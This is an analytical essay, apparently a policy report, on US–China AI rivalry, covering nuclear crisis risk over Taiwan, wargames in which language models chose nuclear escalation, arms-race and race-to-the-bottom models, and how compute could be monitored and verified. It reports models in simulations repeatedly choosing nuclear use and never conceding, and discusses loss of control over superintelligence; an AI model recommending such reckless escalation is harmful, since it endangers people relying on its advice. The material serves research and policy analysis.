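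However, leaders don't like to give up control over nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese governments have both said that humans will decide whether to use them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Together, these are good evidence that neither country is about to let a machine launch its missiles. They are less reassuring about AI that provides warnings and advice, because a president who makes the final decision still relies on what the system reports.

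### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely setting for a US–China crisis, and AI has raised the stakes there. American data centres depend on the island's chips, so a blockade could slow American AI without an attack on the United States. Washington might then see a dispute over sovereignty as a bid for the lead in AI. China has some reason for caution because it couldn't count on capturing the chip factories intact, but if it were falling behind in AI, it might be content to see them stop production.

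China's intentions would probably be unclear at the start of a crisis. Defense One (2026) reported on a July 2026 simulation for American lawmakers in which officials could not tell whether China was applying pressure, imposing a de facto blockade or preparing to invade. Analysts then suspected Chinese hackers of attacking the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. Some attacks caused immediate disruption, while others seemed designed to keep access for later.

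Both countries already look for weaknesses in each other's networks, and a hacker who breaks into a port's computers to spy can often use the same access to shut the port down. AI agents could find many such openings at once, or uncover old intrusions that nobody had noticed. If American officials discovered a hundred intrusions in a week during a blockade, the cause might be preparations for war or just a better search of their own systems. Under the rule above, they wouldn't need to be sure that China was preparing for war before acting.

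If fighting started, AI would speed it up. AI helped American and Israeli forces track targets in the 2026 war with Iran, and American forces struck more than 10,000 of them in the first four weeks. AI Frontiers reports that the Chinese military is building a network to combine data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace so that its forces can find and attack targets quickly. A military that relies on such a network loses much of its strength if the network fails. Each side would therefore have good reason to attack the other's satellites, radars and data links first, and to fear that the other would do the same.

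Some of those satellites and radars may also give warning of nuclear attack. An American strike on them to protect ships near Taiwan could leave Beijing unable to tell whether missiles were coming. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that blinding a rival this way could set off automated retaliation. It recommends gathering more intelligence on where rivals use AI.

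Leaders could also have less time to think. According to AI Frontiers, governments have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response, and missiles that glide and manoeuvre around radars could cut this to less than ten. Such short warning would not be entirely new, since a missile from a nearby submarine could already arrive in about ten minutes.

Small risks can also add up over a long crisis. Schelling described the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, on which nobody can be sure of the risk of slipping. He imagined a threat that carried a 1 percent chance of disaster every week. Over a six-month blockade, that adds up to a 23 percent chance. If faster weapons and ambiguous intrusions raised the weekly risk to 2 percent, the total would be 41 percent, even though no single week would look much more dangerous.

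Governments may also misjudge how far they can escalate without provoking retaliation. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Schar Strategic Gaming Project ran at George Mason University, the players representing China were overconfident that Japan and the United States would back down. They kept escalating until they provoked a serious retaliation they would have preferred to avoid. The account of the game does not mention AI, and a Taiwan crisis could go wrong without it.

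### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In the best-known experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended move and then chose its actual one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going further than the model intended.

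At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. A model chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that began with drastic choices by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four times against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and always used nuclear weapons. In an AI race, a government that expects its rival's lead to become decisive by a certain date also faces a deadline. But the games with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference in GPT-5.2's behavior.

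Payne's rules also penalized restraint. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough gain won the game. Some scenarios included a warning to a player that its opportunity might not come again. Escalation may therefore have been a sensible way for the models to play the game.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found some support for this explanation. They put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear states and let them set their own goals and describe their own moves. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell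 whether the goals or the models were responsible.

A more systematic test had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions about 151 nuclear scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and to use them in less than 2 percent.

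Payne's 95 percent is a share of whole games and the benchmark's 2 percent is a share of single answers, which explains part of the gap between them. His games averaged about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and the way each side's moves provoked the other.

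The models often gave different answers to the same question, which is the benchmark's most worrying result for anyone who wants advice from them. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked a question only once would not know whether the model would answer it the same way again.

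There is also little evidence that Chinese models are generally more aggressive. The Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, chose them least often. In May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reported that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time in an earlier version of the study. By August, every model did so in less than 2 percent of answers, so the earlier figure is a poor basis for policy.

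A model's advice also depends on which country it is advising. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) found that seven older models tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In the 2026 study, the models recommended nuclear options less often to the United States than to any other country. The two studies used different questions and models, so neither pattern reliably predicts what the next model would advise in a Taiwan crisis.

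These experiments are good evidence that a model can be cautious in one setting and reckless in another, but they can't show what leaders would do. The models don't have families or cities to lose, and a leader can reject their advice. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether 8 to 23 percent is high.

### What human players did

In early 2023, CSIS ran a game in which 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience led an imaginary nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power. It randomly divided them into two groups, only one of which knew how advanced the rival's AI was. The rival's moves were fixed in advance and grew steadily more aggressive.

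In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. Knowing about the rival's AI made no statistically significant difference to their choices. More than 60 percent of players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves, and nobody relied on military options alone. Players who didn't know the rival's abilities wanted more diplomatic contact, to find out whether its systems might misread their actions. But CSIS concluded that not knowing the rival's abilities increases the risk of escalation once conventional fighting has begun.

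With about 15 players in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. It also tested how players reacted to knowing about a rival's AI, and did not give them an AI adviser. Still, it counts against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes experienced officials reckless.

War games comparing people with AI models have had conflicting results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a game about a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. In December 2023, George Mason University held another Taiwan Strait game, with human and AI versions of the American National Security Council. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the humans kept escalating while the AI played defensively. Whether AI advice would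 restrain a government may therefore depend on the model, its instructions and the people it advises.

### Better information and the cycle of trust

AI could make a crisis safer. Horowitz points out that a system that recognises a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to decide, and that tired or frightened people also make mistakes. CSIS adds that a well-trained system might be slow to predict war, because wars are rare and most military movements don't lead to one. Good AI would lower the estimated chance of attack when no attack was coming.

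Whether AI helps leaders in a crisis depends on how far they trust it. Horowitz describes a cycle with three stages. At first, people expect too much from a new technology and are most prone to automation bias, which makes this the most dangerous stage for nuclear stability. After accidents and disappointments, they trust it too little, even as it improves. The US Army was slow to adopt breech-loading and repeating rifles in the Civil War because leading generals preferred the muzzle-loaders that soldiers knew. In a crisis, leaders at this stage might ignore an accurate system that could have exposed a false alarm. In the third stage, experience gives people realistic expectations of the technology.

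Horowitz thinks a little mistrust of a good system for detecting missile attacks could protect against automation bias. He also accepts that not every technology goes through the cycle.

The third stage is hard to reach because AI models change so quickly. Officers can learn how a radar behaves over 20 years of use, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and the benchmark results apply only to the versions tested. The cycle could start again with each new model. The two countries could also be at different stages during the same crisis. If Beijing trusted its systems too much and Washington trusted its own too little, China might act on a false alarm while American officials dismissed a correct warning that China was preparing to strike.

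## Whether the race itself would settle or accelerate

A crisis over Taiwan might last weeks, but the competition in AI will go on for years even if the two countries never come close to fighting. Its arms-race stability depends on how strongly each side responds when the other builds up its AI capabilities. Between the world wars, the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described this kind of response in a pair of equations, and Deutsch and Singer later drew on his work.

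### When a build-up levels off

Richardson's model describes two countries that spend *x* and *y* a year on arms. Each country's spending rises in proportion to its rival's, at a reaction rate *k*, and falls in proportion to its own, at a restraint rate *a*, because arms are a burden. It also rises each year by a fixed amount *g*, which represents grievances and ambitions that would make the country arm even if its rival spent nothing.

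change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

If the restraint rate *a* is greater than the reaction rate *k*, each country's spending settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*), where *g* is its grievance. Otherwise, spending grows without limit. In the table, both countries start with spending of 50, a grievance of 30 and a restraint rate of 0.8.

| Year | Each side's spending if the reaction rate is 0.5 | Each side's spending if it is 0.9 |
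|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 65 | 85 |
| 5 | 92 | 264 |
| 10 | 99 | 608 |

With a reaction rate of 0.5, spending levels off at 100. With a rate of 0.9, it grows without limit, because every 100 the rival spends adds 90 to a country's budget, while every 100 the country itself spends takes off only 80. Better relations would not necessarily stop this growth. Cutting the grievance to 15 halves the level at which spending settles at the lower rate, but at the higher rate spending still grows without limit.

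A race can settle even if only one country reacts weakly to the other's spending. When the two countries have different rates, spending levels off if the product of their restraint rates exceeds the product of their reaction rates. For example, if one reacts at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, and both have a restraint rate of 0.8, the products are 0.64 for restraint and 0.45 for reaction, and spending settles at about 268 and 205 respectively.

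Richardson's model assumes that governments respond by habit and never think ahead, and nobody has measured its rates for AI. It is still useful for showing that cost restrains an AI race unusually weakly. Unlike a missile, a data centre can earn back its cost, so companies may keep building long after a finance ministry would have stopped. Building could also slow suddenly if investors lost patience for reasons unrelated to China.

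A runaway race doesn't always end in war. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews the statistical evidence. Early work, including Richardson's, linked rapid arming to war. A later study found that brief bursts of arming did not raise the risk of war. Another found that most arms races raised it, but those involving nuclear build-ups did not.

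### A race for a single prize

In Richardson's model of an arms race, neither country can win. If the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI would gain a lasting advantage, each side has a reason to hurry as well as to spend, and it can save time by taking less care.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that temptation. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", so for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

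Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team would choose slightly less than 0.3 and win, because a 30 percent chance of success is better than nothing. To prevent this, the leader must cut its own safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4, because the other team would have to go below 0.2 to win and would rather lose than take that risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

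The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A race between two teams is much safer than a race among five, but a US–China duopoly is a two-team race only if the teams are governments rather than companies, since the United States alone has three companies at the frontier.

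More knowledge makes things worse in every row. Teams that know they are close have much more reason to think that cutting corners will decide the race than a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead. This result depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed that rule for a race between two states by adding luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. On their scale, a decisiveness of 6 means that a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time.

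States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close cut more corners. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness was above 6, and less dangerous when it was below 6.

Decisiveness can rise during a race, as it did with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb would work. Secrecy and spending increased, and the United States went ahead with its first test although some scientists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

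Other cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use are less convincing. They cite the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, when Washington wrongly believed it was behind, as an example of private knowledge causing risk. The build-up is a fair example of overreaction, but building too many missiles is different from building them carelessly.

AI research has become more predictable as companies have learned how much extra computing power improves a model, which suggests the race will be decisive. But companies that trailed the leader have repeatedly succeeded, which is evidence against this. If finishing six months behind does little harm, there is no single prize and much less reason to cut corners. The danger is greatest if the two countries are still close when their leaders come to believe that whoever takes the next lead will keep it.

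Both models leave out a great deal. Chance fixes each side's capability at the start, safety always reduces speed at the same rate, and nobody can attack, negotiate or drop out. Most versions also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser's carelessness to cause a disaster too, both sides took less care, because each got only part of the benefit of its own caution.

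### Rivals who would rather stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why rivals who would support a joint pause might still fail to stop.

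In their model, which they suggest may also apply to countries, two companies advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A company's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster that ends everyone's profits grows as the most advanced technology improves. Early on, each company wants to continue regardless of what the other does. Later, each wants to stop, but only if the other stops too.

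If each side can see at once when the other stops, the race ends, at the latest, when the proportional gain from continuing while the other stands still no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. In one example, the risk starts at a rate of 0.2 a year and grows exponentially at 40 percent a year. If a company's technology adds 30 percent a year to its profits and the companies don't compete for market share, both stop after one year, with a 22 percent chance that disaster has already happened. If getting ahead also brings a larger market share, the yearly gain for two equal rivals is 80 percent, and they stop after about three and a half years, by which time the chance is 78 percent.

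Perfect information ends the race but still leaves a great deal of danger. When news of a stop travels slowly, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. A company that stopped first would fall behind its rival for some time, while the risk kept growing.

Trust matters as much as information. Suppose each company thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At a middling level of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both possible, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster detection can hurt at this level, because it tempts each company to wait until it sees the other stop.

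*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker result, in which rivals race as though the danger did not exist, however large the shared disaster would be. The difference depends on whether one state's restraint would persuade its rival to stop. A state that expects to suffer the disaster whichever side causes it gains a lot from restraint if the rival would stop too, but little by slowing down alone.

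### Whether the two countries are racing

*Against racing to AGI* defines racing as making decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. By that standard, American officials talk as if they are racing, even though Washington has let some advanced chips go to China. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. In September 2026 Trump played down calls for a slowdown, and his administration has argued against regulation, saying it would help rivals. In August Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

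China's stated priority is still deployment, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They add that much of the lobbying for an American race comes from the technology industry, which stands to gain, and compare this to earlier cases in which interested groups exaggerated foreign threats. But they also cite an October 2025 report that Chinese officials and companies were beginning to talk about superintelligence.

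Spending partly supports their conclusion. In 2025 private investors put 23 times as much into American AI as into Chinese AI, and a country determined to match its rival would probably have made up more of the difference with state funds. But American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so low spending may partly reflect those limits rather than a lack of ambition. Chinese companies have also stayed within months of the American frontier, which they could hardly have done without trying.

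There may also be more than one race. The collection by Kreps and colleagues cites an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five between the United States and China. A country can compete hard in some races while showing little interest in others. China is plainly competing to make its own chips and put AI to work, whatever its leaders think about superintelligence.

In Richardson's terms, the superintelligence race is most plausibly lopsided. American companies react strongly, mostly to one another, and the Chinese government reacts more weakly. Such a race can settle, but only while China's reaction stays weak. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could strengthen it, and American attempts to cut off China's access to chips could do the same.

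### Why racing might defeat itself

The strategic case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that they make racing extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have a strong reason to attack a rival's project to build it before the project succeeded. The argument assumes that governments understand these stakes, so the racing state could not rely on its rival missing the danger. A project of this size would also be hard to hide. If the rival held back because it expected to win the race, the racing state could not count on victory.

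The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. A system able to overpower the Chinese armed forces could presumably overpower the American ones as well. Slower progress would let others catch up, so only a very rapid jump in ability would give one state such an advantage. A rapid jump would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give them enormous power at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

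*Against racing to AGI* concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In its illustration of the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and if only one races it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does. The race becomes a trust dilemma if winning alone is worth only 3, because of the dangers it brings, and mutual restraint is worth 4. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

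This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because they think superintelligence would bring dominance. It is weaker against governments and companies that want better AI for ordinary commercial and military reasons. They are not aiming for a single moment of victory, and they would have reason to continue even if every argument about superintelligence turned out to be wrong.

Most of the evidence that competition already weakens safety comes from companies. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind state in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. He also cites a RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping skilled state hackers out. A country that races with poor security may therefore speed up its rival's progress as well as its own.

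### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would make superintelligence safer, because the United States could spend part of it on extra safety work and still finish first. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader spends its whole lead on safety. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent with a lead of 0.2 and 20 percent with a lead of 0.8.

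*Against racing to AGI* sets out other arguments for speed before rejecting the overall case. Earlier AGI would bring medical and economic benefits sooner. A slowdown could also delay safety research, because researchers may need advanced systems, both to study and as assistants, to learn how to control them.

The weak point in Aschenbrenner's argument is its assumption that the United States would use its lead over China to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern about controlling superintelligence, and that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack first. The lead over China may also be the wrong one to measure, because the three leading American companies are racing one another. A national lead gives them time for safety work only if the government makes all three slow down together.

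Mazarr's advice not to fall far behind is still sound, but keeping up takes less haste than trying to win outright.

### Where the two kinds of stability conflict

Some measures that would calm a crisis would speed up the peacetime race, and the reverse is also true.

| Measure | Effect in a crisis | Effect on the peacetime race |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersing data centres | Helps, because an attack would achieve less | Harms, because a bid for dominance is harder to stop |
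| Keeping data centres visible | Harms if they are exposed, because an attacker knows what to hit | Helps, because the rival has less to guess |
| Sharing capability data | Usually helps, by preventing false alarms | Helps if the two are far apart, and may harm if they are close |
| Missile defence | Harms, by putting retaliation in doubt | Harms, because the rival builds more missiles |
| A pledge to slow down | Helps by giving leaders time, but suspected cheating could start a crisis | Helps if each side trusts the other and can soon detect cheating |

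Like Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, dispersal has the drawback of shielding a bid for dominance as well as a peaceful project. It can also look like a build-up. If a country adds 50% more data centres purely as spares, its rival may see a programme that is 50% larger and respond to that. But Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that most measures to protect AI projects add little offensive power, so a rival has less to fear from them than from new weapons.

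Visible data centres let a rival judge how fast a programme is growing, so it has less need to assume the worst. During a confrontation, the rival could use the same information to choose targets. A country could avoid much of this trade-off by declaring where its data centres are and protecting them. But it could not then offer the stronger reassurance that comes from being easy to sabotage. Mueller doubts that the United States could offer that anyway, because its AI industry is so large and private companies own most of it.

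Shared data about capabilities could stop a government from acting on a false report that its rival is close to dominance. But the data might show that the two are nearly level in a race that a small lead could decide, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect both sides to cut corners on safety in that situation. Sharing is therefore safest early, before either side thinks the race is nearly over. It would also do less harm if the two governments exchanged safety methods along with test results.

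Missile defence harms both arms-race and crisis stability when the rival has a small arsenal. Suppose China wants to be sure that 20 warheads would get through. It needs 20 to survive an attack if there is no missile defence, but 100 if a shield stops 80 percent of them. James Fearon, in the same collection, warns that AI could drive such a nuclear arms race by improving missile defence. The extra warheads China would build in response would worsen the race but could make a crisis safer, as its present build-up could.

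A pledge to slow down would reduce the pressure to build and remove the deadlines that make waiting look dangerous, but either country could cheat. If each country gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, as assumed earlier, one that secretly kept going for six months would gain seven points on a rival that had stopped, enough to erase the American lead in the earlier example. If automated research had doubled its pace, it would gain 14. Because each government would know this, an ambiguous report of a hidden data centre could cause the confrontation that the pledge was meant to prevent. The problem would largely be avoided if both governments could check compliance within weeks, but a pledge that neither could check might be more dangerous than no pledge at all.

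## What each side can see of the other's progress

The value of a pledge to slow down depends on how well each government can check that the other is keeping it. Each can already learn a good deal about the other's progress from its data centres, power use, chip shipments and released models. Algorithms, unreleased models and military uses of AI are much harder to observe.

### What outsiders can observe

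Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and distinctive cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of proposed enforcement methods, reports that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites may go undetected.

They also describe how Epoch AI tried to find the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips using permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch located the buildings that house 15 percent of them and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and nearly 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, since Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public sources.

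Even a complete count of AI chips would reveal little about who was developing what. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded American developers together probably used less than half. A government could therefore move many existing chips to frontier research without constructing new data centers.

Released models are the easiest to examine. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so American analysts can run and test them as much as they like. Chinese analysts can only send questions to the leading American models, but they can learn a great deal about American companies, whose staff talk to reporters and whose security is often poor.

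An image of a data centre's roof doesn't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or plan air strikes.

### Three cases from late 2026

In November, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. She drew on more than two dozen sources, some of whom described a debate about keeping future frontier models inside the companies. In December, Anthropic published a chart that supports part of her account. About three hours later, the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the chart includes internal models from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

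Beijing therefore knows that these models exist and how they score on a chart, but not what else they can do or who is using them. If American companies kept their best models to themselves, Chinese companies would seem to be catching up even while the real gap grew.

The second case is the computing power needed to train a good model. In December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported in China that he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. McCandlish warned that a rule covering only models above 10²⁶ operations would miss capable ones, and said Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵.

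A rough calculation shows why this matters to anyone looking for a secret project. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of that.

| Chips | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 10 months | 1 month |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 1 month | 3 days |

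A site at the limit of reliable satellite detection could reach the higher threshold in ten months. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need, and noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

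Nesov's caution is reasonable. The figures also leave out the experiments through which Anthropic learned to train so efficiently, which a secret project would have to repeat or steal. But the United States and China each have far more than 10,000 chips, so the number of chips doesn't clearly limit how good either country's best model can be. It is more useful for estimating how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments it can try.

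The third case is a discovery that counting chips would not have shown. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not reveal the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards.

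For a time, Washington knew of flaws that may also affect Chinese networks. Beijing can't tell how long that lasted or whether American spies used the knowledge. Washington has a similar worry, since the companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Neither government can rule out that the other has made a similar discovery and kept it secret.

### Could either side watch well enough for MAIM?

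The threat of mutual sabotage works only if each side can recognise the other's bid for dominance. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers gives four reasons to doubt that they can. One is that governments mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, while progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn from less data. DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, partly because its developers had saved so much computing through better algorithms.

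Progress may come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency has understood them. Work is spread over many companies and sites, which makes it hard for any spy service to monitor. Spying can itself provoke a confrontation, because an agent well placed to judge a rival's progress is also well placed to steal its technology.

A government could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and order sabotage, which could start a crisis between two countries that had both been behaving normally. Or they might miss a new kind of model altogether, which would leave the threat of sabotage useless. Arnold adds that a state has reason to spread false information that understates its progress, since this would protect it from sabotage.

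Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded some of this. They wrote that states need to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", and relied on espionage being fairly easy for now. They expect AI-assisted verification to help once AI development needs less computing and fewer large sites. Arnold answers that the verification tools don't exist and may not arrive until progress has passed the critical point.

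The cases from late 2026 support Arnold's view of what governments should count. They also support the proposal's view of espionage, at least against American companies, since a foreign intelligence service could presumably find as many employees willing to talk as Axios did. Arnold thinks Chinese companies are much harder to infiltrate. If so, Beijing could see an American bid for dominance more clearly than Washington could see a Chinese one, and Washington would be more likely to act on a guess.

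### Why checking can cost too much

Inspections can make the states that accept them less safe. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this trade-off between transparency and security in 2020. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without showing the inspecting state how to defeat its rival.

Suppose that a limit on AI is worth 3 to each state, cheating on it without being caught is worth 10, and racing is worth 0. A state caught cheating goes back to racing. Each state will keep the agreement only if inspectors have at least a 70 percent chance of catching it cheating, because at 70 percent cheating is also worth 3 on average. Both will sign if the secrets they each lose to such thorough inspections are worth 1 to them, but neither will if those secrets are worth 5, even though both would prefer the limit to racing if they could keep their secrets.

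Fear of an AI disaster would make agreement easier. If each state valued the limit at 6, a 40 percent chance of catching cheats would be enough, and both would sign even if inspections lowered their payoffs by 5.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would reveal too much about a country's armed forces. They judge a technology by how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely it has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Warplanes are common in modern armed forces, but they look different from airliners. Nuclear technology has peaceful and military uses, but it is confined to a few specialised sites, so an inspector in a power station learns little about a country's army. AI is widespread, and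 its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. An inspector who wanted to know whether a model was helping to plan air strikes might need to see the model, its training data and how the armed forces used it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Governments can sometimes move a technology out of the dead zone by making its military and civilian uses easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, which made them easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that armed forces could likewise run their AI on separate networks and distinct hardware, under standards set by a cartel of leading states and companies. That would make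 military AI easier to count, but it wouldn't stop a government from using civilian models in a war, and they accept that converting those models could take only hours.

Vaynman and Volpe's argument is strongest against limits on what AI is used for. Checking that nobody has trained a model above a certain size requires much less knowledge of what the model does, and checking that a data centre is switched off requires almost none. But better algorithms are making size a poorer measure of danger. Rules would then have to cover what models can do, and inspectors would need to see more of what each side wants to keep secret. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that commercial competition will keep breakthroughs public, which looks doubtful if companies start to keep their best models to themselves.

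### Accounting for computing power

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. The three technical methods are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and espionage. In principle, any one of the six could catch a violation on its own, so a cheater would have to evade them all.

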